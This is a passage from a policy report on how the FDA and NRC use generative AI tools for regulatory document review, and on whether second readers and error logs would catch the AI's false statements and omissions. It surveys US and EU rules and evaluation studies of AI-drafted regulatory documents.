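# Second readers and error logs for AI-assisted document review in regulatory agencies

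## AI in regulatory document review and the two safeguards

In regulatory document review, staff at a government agency read what a company submits, test it against the evidence and the law, and write down whether the agency should approve it. Drug makers need this review before they may sell a medicine, and nuclear plant owners need it before they may build or modify a reactor. The agency produces its own documents (reviews, memos, letters), and the approval or licence rests on them. Since 2025 two US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), have given their staff generative AI tools, which write text in response to requests. The tools can summarise, compare and draft documents, but they also make mistakes, some of which are hard to spot. Two safeguards could catch these mistakes, or at least count them: a second person who validates what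 the AI wrote, and a formal record of the AI suggestions that turn out to be wrong.

### How the FDA reviews a new drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States files a new drug application or, for a biological product such as a vaccine, a biologics licence application. The file follows an international layout called the Common Technical Document. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2022) lists its five modules: administrative information, overviews and summaries, quality (what the drug consists of and how the company makes it), reports of nonclinical studies, and reports of clinical studies. The second module contains the company's own summary of the evidence, so a reviewer who gives an AI tool that module instead of the study reports will get a summary of the company's summary.

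At the agency, a team divides the file by discipline, as FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* sets out. A medical officer reviews the clinical studies, a toxicology specialist reviews the animal studies, and a statistician reviews the trial analyses. A clinical pharmacologist examines how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and chemists, biologists and microbiologists examine its composition and manufacture. Each writes a primary review, assessing the evidence in one discipline and recommending an action.

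Supervisors then read the reviews in the order set out in FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), a procedure that the agency's drug centre still listed in February 2026. A discipline team leader signs off on the primary review, and writes a secondary review if he or she disagrees with it. A cross-discipline team leader makes sure that all the discipline reviews are complete and files a further review. The director of the review division writes another, normally the "summary review", which records each discipline's conclusions, the disagreements, and how the team resolved them. The division director also signs the letter to the company for some applications, while for others an office director writes a further review and then signs the letter. Before anyone signs the letter, a project manager collects all of this into an "action package" and circulates it. The letter approves the drug,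 approves it tentatively, or lists the deficiencies that prevent approval.

Later reviews can therefore repeat a statement from a primary review. For example, the medical officer's count of liver injuries may reappear in the cross-discipline review and again in the summary review, and each later author can take it from the previous review.

### Elsa and HALO

On 2 June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, a reading, writing and summarising assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ordinary chatbots. The agency said its uses included summarising adverse events (harms that patients suffer while taking a product), comparing product labels, and speeding up the review of clinical trial plans. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Marty Makary, then the commissioner, quoted a reviewer as saying they now did in six minutes what used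 to take two to three days.

The staff who spoke to Al-Faruque that week reported mixed results with Elsa. Two senior officials asked it who ran the agency, and it named a former commissioner and a chief counsel who had left in 2021. A reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. Elsa's screen displayed a notice that the tool can make mistakes and that users should verify its responses.

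More serious reports followed in July, when CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. But three told CNN that it cited studies that do not exist or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said, as quoted in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Elsa also had no access to many of the documents reviewers need to judge safety and effectiveness, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025). Makary responded that he had not heard those specific concerns and that use of Elsa was voluntary. A health department spokesperson told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied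 on some people who had never used the current version.

Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, had already given the agency's technical answer at a conference in June. He said that Elsa "can't hallucinate", or make things up, when it works on documents because its design forces it to give citations. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) records that he then limited this claim to work with a document library and forced citations, and said that without them Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that in July he again acknowledged that Elsa shared this problem with other language models.

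Forced citations make checking quicker because the reader knows where to look, but they are weaker protection than Walsh's first statement implied. A real citation can accompany a misreading of the study, and misread studies were among the employees' complaints.

These accounts are few and anonymous, and none includes a count of errors. They also concern software that the FDA has since replaced several times. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes one such change, in which the underlying model went from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. The accounts are good evidence that reviewers encountered invented and distorted studies in 2025, but they don't show how often this happens with the current version. Nobody could settle the dispute between the employees and the department at the time either, because neither side had published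 any figures.

Use of Elsa still grew. Walsh put it at around 6,000 staff a week in June 2025, and by December FDA (2025) reported that more than 70% of staff used it voluntarily. Both figures cover all uses, including administrative tasks, so they do not measure how many review documents contain AI-drafted text. FDA (2025) also announced "agentic" tools, which plan and carry out a task in several steps. The agency said they would assist with tasks including pre-market reviews and "review validation", but did not explain the latter phrase.

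On 6 May 2026 FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents, analyse data, draw charts, search the web through a secured feature, turn scanned pages into searchable text, and run custom agents that staff set up. At the same time the agency merged more than 40 sources and systems for application and submission data into one platform, HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), and began connecting Elsa to it. Previously, reviewers had to upload documents into each chat. Once Elsa is connected, staff can query the agency's own data. Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who can search earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, clinical evidence and adverse event reports all at once.

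This saves a lot of searching. According to Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, agency officials said at a conference in May that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review. But it also changes what the reviewer knows. The reviewer who uploaded test reports in 2025 knew which documents the tool had. When the software retrieves the documents and misses a relevant one, the answer doesn't show that it is missing. Athni adds that an error in retrieval or synthesis can now spread beyond a single query and through the review.

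Steven Musser of the FDA's food programme, one of the officials at the conference, pointed to another limit. The tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing the quality of any of those studies. Such a summary can mislead even when its counts are correct.

The FDA relies on human verification to address this, stating in its May release that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would mean checking every input to a query across forty merged systems, which would use up much of the time the tool had saved. The release also leaves open whether the expert who verifies is the person who ran the query, and whether the check leaves any record.

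The people who led the programme have since left. Makary resigned that same month, and by July Walsh and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had left too. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, who found it unclear what leadership and governance structure now supported agency-wide efforts. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner in May, said AI remained a top priority. Sara Brenner replaced him at the end of November, also in an acting capacity, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. Federal agencies now officially write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the agency's website (FDA, 2026), so anyone looking for current FDA policy on AI needs to search for both terms.

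### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's tools

The NRC has moved more slowly and published less. Its inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, has four entries. Two were in use: SimplifAI, which retrieves and generates text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work, and Microsoft's Copilot, for routine administrative tasks and communication. The other two were still in preparation: staff access to several AI models through a single service called USAi, and a test of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini for Government.

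SimplifAI dates from August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents without searching the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency's developers gave the tool background on the NRC's mission and principles of good regulation, so users don't have to include that background in each question. Basia Sall, the chief data officer, told FedScoop that the NRC had combined many different uses into those four inventory entries and that most were still pilots. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the inventory which licensing documents contain model-drafted text.

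### The two safeguards

In this report, an *AI-generated passage* is a sentence, table entry or section of a review document that an AI tool drafted, even if a person later edited it. The *first reader* is the reviewer who used the tool and is responsible for the draft. A *second reader* is a different qualified person who validates the AI-generated passages before the agency relies on the document.

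The other safeguard is an *error log*, a structured record of AI suggestions that turned out to be wrong. An agency keeps one so that it can count these errors, trace them and act on them. An *AI suggestion* is anything the tool offers a reviewer, including draft passages, summaries, flags, extracted figures and proposed conclusions.

Both safeguards address two kinds of error. A *false statement* is an error in the text, such as an invented study or a wrong number. An *omission* is something left out of the text, with no sign on the page that it is missing.

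In a hypothetical case, a medical officer asks the tool to summarise liver safety in a trial. The draft reads: "Serious liver injury occurred in 4 of 612 patients on the drug and 3 of 608 on placebo." The study report, a scanned document, gives 14 patients on the drug, and an appendix describes one of them whose liver failed. The draft does not mention that patient. Together, the false number and the omission make a drug with more than four times the placebo rate of serious liver injury look about as safe as placebo. The medical officer polishes the wording and passes the draft on.

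Before looking at the draft, the second reader reads the study report and writes down how many serious liver injuries there were in each group and which cases a decision-maker would want to know about. He counts 14 and 3, and notes the liver failure. When he opens the draft, he sees both errors. A colleague who had started from the draft and checked its figures against the report's table would probably have caught the wrong number too, but nothing in the draft would have led that colleague to the appendix, where the missing patient was recorded.

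Correcting the draft fixes only one document, so the second reader also records the two errors in the error log to help the agency find similar errors elsewhere. He enters them separately, with the tool's original wording, what the source contains, the version of the tool, the request that produced the text, and the stage at which he found the problem. Some weeks later, a toxicologist logs a table from another scanned report in which a figure has also lost its first digit. Without the log, each of them would have treated the missing digit as an isolated typo, but together the entries suggest a fault in how the software converts scanned tables. The agency can now warn staff, report the fault to the developers, and reopen earlier reviews that drew on scanned tables, in case one contains an *escaped error*, meaning one that passed every check and reached a document the agency relies on.

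### Signatures and usage logs

A natural objection is that the FDA already has second readers, since every primary review goes through several supervisors. Walsh made this argument in June 2025, saying that work at the agency passes through "multiple layers of individuals" and that there was not really a chance the FDA would release something many people had not reviewed.

The layers of review probably work well against conspicuous errors. A toxicology team leader, for example, is likely to notice a citation to a famous study that never took place. But signing off on a review is not the same as reading it a second time. Under the 2016 procedure, the team leader signs off on the review as a whole and has to write something only if they disagree, so when they agree there is no record of what they looked at. The procedure includes no instruction to check particular sentences against the source,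 though it leaves the details of sign-off to a separate desk guide, and conscientious team leaders may well check anyway. It predates generative AI by years, so it has no step for telling the supervisor which passages a tool drafted.

There are also fewer layers of review than the list of titles suggests. When a cross-discipline team leader also leads the team for one discipline, that person signs the discipline's primary review, and their cross-discipline review then serves as its secondary review. More senior readers rely largely on what people below them have written. In the liver example, a division director could see the figure 4 in three documents and take them for three independent confirmations. The draft's smooth prose adds to the risk because people tend to go along with automated output (automation bias).

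A supervisor can still be a second reader, because the role depends on the task rather than on who does it. A team leader fills the role by knowing which passages came from the tool and checking them against the study reports before the review goes further.

A technical usage log can similarly be confused with an error log. At the May 2026 conference, Mantha described how the FDA connects its models to data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking an AI model to outside data sources. Turow reports that this lets the agency keep an audit trail, so that staff can trace an output to the information behind it. This audit trail is a technical usage log, which can show who asked what, when, and which documents the software retrieved. It stores the draft with 4 liver injuries in the same format as a correct draft. Only a person who has gone back to the study report knows that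 the draft is wrong, and an error log starts from that person's judgement.

The two records are worth having together. Turow points out that AI outputs can vary from one query to the next. A reviewer who repeats a request to show a colleague a mistake may get a correct answer the second time, leaving the stored original as the only proof of the error. Once someone has logged an error, the usage log can help find other reviewers who asked for similar material from the same version.

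The FDA also has REN Bench, an automated framework that tests model outputs against the agency's own datasets. This comes closer to an error log because it separates right answers from wrong ones. But it can find only the errors that its datasets expose, and reviewers may find different ones while reviewing an application. At the NRC, Nicholas Buggs, the chief enterprise architect in the information office, told FedScoop that his team constantly gets feedback on SimplifAI from users and adjusts the tool. That feedback could go into an error log if someone recorded it in a fixed form and others could search it.

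### What the FDA and NRC have published

The FDA's public commitments are its May 2026 statement that experts verify everything, the on-screen notices, and the training, guidance and pop-up messages that Walsh mentioned in 2025. These cover verification in general, without specifying a second person or mentioning a record of what the verification found. In February 2026, no title in the *Manual of Policies and Procedures*, where the FDA's drug centre publishes its internal procedures, mentioned AI. This is limited evidence, because it covers only the titles of one centre's published procedures, and a document with another title could contain a rule on AI. The NRC states that it does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement, a principle that covers who decides but does not specify how anyone checks.

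Searches found no published requirement at either agency for a second reader of AI-generated passages or for an error log. Either agency may have unreleased internal instructions, and both also have external legal duties.

For now, some of the checking falls to the companies. Turow advises them to scrutinise what the FDA sends them for AI-generated reasoning, especially since officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug promotion. Companies will presumably do this carefully, but they see only what the agency sends or publishes. They also have more reason to look for errors that hurt their products than to report errors that help them.

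## What current rules require

The outside rules that bind the FDA and the NRC mostly concern how an agency chooses, tests and supervises an AI tool. They deal much less with the text the tool produces, and no federal rule described here requires a second person to check an AI-generated passage against its source.

### The White House memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued the main US rule, memorandum M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), is addressed to all executive agencies and expressly includes independent regulators, so it covers the NRC as well as the FDA. Every agency must list its AI uses once a year. Agencies also had 270 days, until the end of December 2025, to develop a policy on generative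 AI with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms", though each agency decides what counts as adequate.

Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety and critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients and designing, building or testing equipment that would endanger people if it failed. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary of that decision.

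Before an agency deploys AI for a high-impact use, it must test the tool under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, the quality of the data behind it, and the harm it might do. Afterwards, the agency must monitor performance, train the people who operate the tool, and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". People affected by a decision should have access to a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. The agency must also give users and the public a way to comment where appropriate.

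A second person, who works inside the agency but took no part in developing the AI, must review the impact assessment, and any comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. But this reviewer reads a document about the tool and may never see a draft that the tool wrote. In the liver example, neither a thorough assessment of the summarising tool nor a conscientious independent review of that assessment would reveal that the tool had turned 14 injuries into 4.

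The monitoring duty comes closest to requiring an error log. Agencies must test their high-impact uses of AI and have people review them periodically, "where feasible", to find adverse impacts. An agency could do this by collecting errors from its reviewers every day, or by running a benchmark once a year without ever asking reviewers what errors they found.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for high-impact uses, and must stop using any AI function that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, though the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption could matter at the NRC, whose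 chief data officer described most of its AI uses as pilots, but it would not cover SimplifAI, which the NRC lists as deployed.

### Whether a drafting tool counts as high-impact

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses of AI that an agency may declare collectively instead of describing one by one. They include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, searching agency information, scheduling meetings and booking travel. An agency must still report any high-impact use on the list individually.

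The guidance defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI, so the classification depends mainly on how a reviewer uses Elsa. Using it for meeting notes is clearly not high-impact, but using it to summarize liver injuries in a drug trial is harder to classify. Approving the drug plainly affects human health, so the dispute is over whether the summary was "a principal basis" for the approval. If the medical officer took the figure from Elsa, and every supervisor took it from the medical officer, the finding on liver safety was based on the AI's output. Vought also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

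However, a footnote to the memorandum allows that AI used in a high-impact process may not be high-impact itself, because the decision does not rest on its output. For example, a reviewer who has read the study report and asks Elsa to tidy the prose is relying on the report. An agency can argue that its AI is not high-impact by saying that all its reviewers work this way.

This makes the classification depend on how carefully people check, which an agency cannot determine from a description of the software. It also gives agencies an incentive to promise that experts verify everything, because that promise is a reason to leave the tool out of the high-impact category, which exempts it from the memorandum's oversight duties.

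The health department, which includes the FDA, rated only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact in its 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Neither was at the FDA. The department listed both as not yet deployed, but it also recorded that a contractor began using one of them, an identity-checking tool for Medicare and Medicaid, in 2024. The share rated high-impact was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The health department had presumed that another 13 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. One of these tools reads scanned notices about the parents of children separated from their families. The department reasoned that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its outputs were not a principal basis for decisions.

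Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether this was a faithful or an opportunistic reading of the definition, and objected that the public justification was only two sentences long. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions. A low count of high-impact uses does not prove that the department misclassified anything, and NASA reported only one out of 425. Still, the example is directly relevant to document review because extracting a number from a scanned page sounds like clerical work, but in the liver case the error arose at that step.

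Other officials have differed on which uses count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. Pre-employment screening, however, is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The inspector general for Veterans Affairs described staff use of AI chat tools there as high-impact, according to FedScoop. Under the governance policy of the IRS, the federal tax agency, a second person can review and override a decision to take a use off the presumed list.

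The strict rules currently do not cover a general drafting tool unless the agency decides otherwise. The NRC's inventory page lists a stage of development for each of its four entries but no risk rating, so it does not show what the NRC decided about SimplifAI.

### What auditors found at the tax agency

Records may be missing even when an agency accepts that a use is high-impact. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The audit covered five deployed high-impact uses that help the IRS select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, ExecutiveGov (2026) reports, and the other three had assessments written under guidance older than M-25-21. Four of the five had no records of data quality testing. The fifth had documents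 on its testing, oversight and change management.

The staff told the auditors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. Their managers agreed that better documentation would help with decisions about risk but "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" the procedures, according to the report quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. They also said that as of July the Treasury had not sent them guidance on implementing the memorandum. The IRS accepted both recommendations. It said that on 13 July it had introduced a standard process for evaluating data quality, and that it would finish the missing impact assessments by November.

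The audit covered five uses at one agency, so it cannot give a failure rate for the government, and it examined data quality rather than errors in AI-written text. Its finding about missing records is still relevant to document review. The staff may well have done every check they described, but they had no test records for four of the five uses. The FDA's statement that experts verify all inputs and outputs would be just as hard to confirm if those experts left no record.

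Like the tax agency, the Agriculture Department fell behind. MeriTalk reports that the department had no generative AI policy by December 2025 and missed the April 2026 deadline for its critical AI systems. Its inspector general concluded that it had put AI implementation ahead of cybersecurity and governance. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommended a risk assessment before any AI technology reaches the department's network.

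### Which drafts an agency must keep

A separate law, the Federal Records Act, requires agencies to keep adequate documentation of their decisions. In August, the National Archives and Records Administration issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Under this guidance, whether a prompt, an output or an audit trail becomes a federal record depends on what the agency does with it. Relying on it in a decision, circulating it to others or adding it to an agency system all count towards making it a record.

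Even when an AI output counts as a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. Some AI records can be "transitory", which staff may destroy when they no longer need them. Others can be "intermediary", which staff may destroy once the next version exists. A first draft reporting 4 liver injuries could plausibly be intermediary. When someone corrects the number to 14, the agency might lawfully delete the only evidence that the tool got it wrong. An agency that wants to learn from such errors therefore has to copy the original wording into a log.

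### Why a court could set a decision aside

M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so a company or patient cannot sue an agency simply for ignoring it. They would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The Supreme Court explained the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice. The decision is arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

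Both kinds of AI error fit this test. If an agency justifies approving a drug by saying that 4 patients suffered serious liver injury, but the study report in its files gives 14, its explanation contradicts the evidence. If nobody considered the patient whose liver failed, the agency arguably missed an important aspect of the problem. The agency could not later defend the decision in court with a better argument, because judges assess the reasons it gave at the time. Reasons that relied on an invented study would be particularly hard to defend.

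This argument is limited because it depends on a flaw in the reasoning, regardless of who or what wrote it. An unchecked AI passage that happens to be correct would probably survive a challenge. Courts also disregard errors that did not affect the outcome, and they defer heavily to agencies on scientific questions. A challenger might argue instead that Congress entrusted the decision to an official, and that someone who signs text without examining it has not made a decision. But judges presume that officials did their work properly, and they rarely let litigants question officials about how they reached a conclusion. Without documents, a challenger would struggle to prove that nobody checked the text.

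Litigation is a poor defence against AI errors that make a drug look safer than it is. A company has a motive and a right to sue if the FDA turns down its drug because of an AI error, but it has no reason to sue if the error led to approval. Other people may lack standing, the legal right to bring a case. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it neither prescribed nor used the drug. Nuclear licensing is somewhat more open, since people who live near a plant can ask to take part in the hearing on its licence.

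None of these rules requires an agency to appoint a second reader, but a dated note of what a second reader checked would help the agency show that its staff had examined the evidence. An error log could help or hurt the agency in court, because it could show that the agency corrected its mistakes or that it kept using a tool it knew to be faulty. Some judges have tightened the rules for their own drafts. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, for example, has a second law clerk review his.

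### Europe's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets an explicit two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

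The word "separately" in the Act does not require the second person to reach a view before learning the first person's decision. Someone who sees a colleague's "yes" and then looks at the two faces could arguably satisfy the wording.

The Act's logging articles cover the wider class of "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, and for remote biometric identification the log must include who verified each result. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, to keep the logs for at least six months, and to report serious incidents. These logs mostly record usage, so they can show that two people confirmed a match but not whether the match was correct.

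These articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. Even then, they are unlikely to apply to document review. The annex covers fields such as education, employment, policing and access to public benefits, and does not mention the assessment of medicines. It also covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, but a tool that summarises a reactor application is not used to run the plant.

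### Advice from medicines and data regulators

In September 2024, the European Medicines Agency and the heads of the national medicines agencies published principles for their staff who use large language models. The principles advise staff to protect confidential data when writing prompts, to think critically about the answers and cross-check them, and to know whom to consult and where to report problems. This guidance is closer to daily review work than anything in M-25-21. However, it is only advice, and it leaves the cross-checking to the person who used the tool. The problem reports could feed an error log, but the principles do not prescribe a form for one.

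The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations that use AI in decisions about people to log when a human reviewer overrides the AI's output, and why. The regulator is concerned that human review can become a formality. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as fully automated, which brings extra restrictions.

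Unlike a usage log, a log like this records human judgement. It would still need adapting for a drug or reactor review. An override is a yes-or-no event, but a reviewer who corrects one figure in a ten-page summary may not think of that as an override. Reviewers also override correct suggestions, sometimes by mistake, so an agency would have to check each entry against the source before counting it as an AI error.

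### What the FDA asks of drug makers

The FDA holds companies to a stricter standard than any it has published for itself. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, the instructions for making each product. The agency faulted the firm for not reviewing these documents and told it that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. The firm also had not known it had to validate its manufacturing process, and said the AI agent had never told it. Someone who did not already know the rule might have missed this omission even after reading the AI's documents carefully.

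The regulations behind the letter predate generative AI by decades. One person must prepare and sign a master production record, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. When a batch shows an unexplained discrepancy, the manufacturer must investigate it, extend the investigation to other batches that may share the fault, and record its conclusions in writing. These rules cover most of what a second reader and an error log would do, and they apply whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft.

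An error in a review can do more widespread damage than an error in a production record, because an approval covers every batch made under it. The FDA could fairly reply that a wrong number in a review still has to get past several supervisors, while a wrong quantity in a production record can go straight into a medicine. But the manufacturing rules show that the agency considers an independent, signed second check practical in routine work.

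| Rule | Whom it binds | Second person? | Error record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, ordinary AI uses | US federal agencies | No | No |
| M-25-21, high-impact uses | US federal agencies | Yes, to review the impact assessment of the tool, though not the text it writes | No, but agencies must monitor for adverse impacts |
| Federal Records Act | US federal agencies | No | No, and staff may be free to destroy faulty drafts |
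| Administrative Procedure Act | US federal agencies, when someone sues | No, though proof of a check helps the defence | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Users of remote biometric identification, from December 2027 | Yes, at least two people, with exceptions | No, but the system logs who verified each match |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | No | Automatic event logs and reports of serious incidents |
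| European Medicines Agency principles | Nobody; advice to staff of medicines regulators | No, the user cross-checks | Staff should report problems |
| UK Information Commissioner's advice | Nobody directly; advice on decisions about people | A human reviews the AI's output | Yes, overrides with reasons |
| FDA manufacturing rules | Drug makers | Yes, for master production records | Yes, for unexplained discrepancies, whatever their cause |

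## What AI errors look like and why reviewers miss them

Most of these rules and promises rely on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. How often someone notices depends on what the errors look like and how people read text that is usually right.

### Errors in AI-drafted regulatory documents

The most detailed published account of such errors comes from industry. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AutoIND, a drafting tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A company files an investigational new drug application before it first tests a drug in people, and includes written summaries of the laboratory and animal studies. The team took two applications that staff at the drug maker Takeda had written manually and the FDA had cleared, and used AutoIND to draft new summaries from the original study reports.

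The first application had 61 reports totaling 18,870 pages, and AutoIND produced a full draft in 3.7 hours. The second had 58 reports totaling 11,425 pages, and its draft took 2.6 hours. Takeda's writers estimated that each set of summaries would take about 100 hours by hand, so the saving is about 97%. However, this figure compares a measured time with an estimate. It also covers only the first draft, not the time needed to find and fix the errors.

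An experienced regulatory writer scored the two drafts on seven qualities. Correctness was above 89% in every part of both drafts. Completeness was much lower, particularly in the toxicology summaries, which scored 32% and 59%. The toxicology summaries scored only 6.7% and 37% on emphasis, meaning whether the draft brings out the most important findings. The drafts were three to five times as long as documents written by experts, and they covered methods at length but results only briefly.

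Some of the false statements were simple slips, such as confusing an onset of 7 hours with one of 11, or an increase with a decrease. Others needed more knowledge to spot. The drafts described dose-response relationships (effects that grow with the dose) where none existed. They also gave a "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which test animals show no harm, for experiments done outside a living body, which cannot produce one.

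About 35% of the summaries also lacked essential details of the study design. The reviewers found that group sizes, dosing schedules and results from control groups were missing, and without these nobody can verify a claimed dose-response relationship. The dose formulation analysis, in which the laboratory tests whether the animals received the drug at the intended concentration, was missing from every summary that should have reported it.

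Eser and colleagues nevertheless report "no critical regulatory errors". They had defined a critical error in advance as a misrepresentation or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. Their two examples were a wrongly attributed no-adverse-effect level and a missing dose formulation analysis, and the drafts contained errors of both kinds. They may have counted none as critical because the expert panel thought no single error would necessarily have stopped a regulator from accepting the document. Several members of the team work for Weave, the company that sells AutoIND, and only one person scored the drafts. The reported errors are more credible than the claim that none was critical, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults.

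Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, found similar problems in a nuclear case study, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026). They used a Microsoft drafting tool running GPT-4o to write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter covered a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in the laboratory's test facility for very small reactors.

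Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter found features of other reactor types in it, including emergency core cooling and boric acid to control the reaction. One objected that it gave a power of 600 megawatts, when the facility can hold reactors of up to 20 megawatts. They also found leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the software's AI agents. Even so, they estimated that starting from this draft would halve the work of writing the chapter.

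The team also gave the instructions for one section to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at the test pressure, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, a figure found in none of the sources. Both newer models gave the correct limit and scored 5 out of 5 for factual correctness. But GPT-5.2 did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when readings such as power or temperature go out of range. Claude described that system in detail and scored 5 on every measure.

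One section is too little to rank the products, and newer models have come out since. However, the GPT-5.2 draft got full marks for its facts but left out a major safety system. A better model may therefore make fewer of the false statements that readers can look up while still leaving omissions, which are harder to find.

Some of the Microsoft tool's gaps arose because the software that indexed the source documents could not process tables or images, so the model never received the information in them.

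Both studies tested documents that applicants write, whereas agency reviewers assess them. But both jobs involve condensing long technical reports, and most of these errors arose at that step.

### Why rereading does not find omissions

In the liver example, the medical officer can check the wrong number against the study report because the number is on the page. An invented study is even easier to catch because she can search for it and find that it does not exist.

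A reviewer can't catch an omission by checking each sentence in the draft against its source, because every sentence could be correct even though the draft leaves out a patient. To notice the missing patient, she has to read the study report and consider what a summary of it should contain.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that reviewing an AI-drafted court filing cannot fulfil a lawyer's duty to find errors of omission, "even in principle". A lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database, but can discover that the draft omits a controlling precedent only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do.

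Reviewers can notice some omissions from a summary without opening the study reports, because regulatory documents have many compulsory parts. A toxicologist who knows that a summary must report the dose formulation analysis, for example, can see that it is missing. A checklist would help less experienced reviewers do the same, but it covers only what somebody could list in advance. It would not catch the omission of one patient's liver failure that was reported in an appendix. And when a checklist does reveal a gap, the reviewer still has to open the report to learn what belongs there.

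Omissions can be hard to notice even in a simple list. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company supervised an AI agent that browses the web. One task was to find all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe site and save them to a file. Five of the ten completed attempts ended with a wrong result, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section. The participants could read a log of every step the agent took, but a list with recipes missing looks much like a complete one.

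### How automation bias develops

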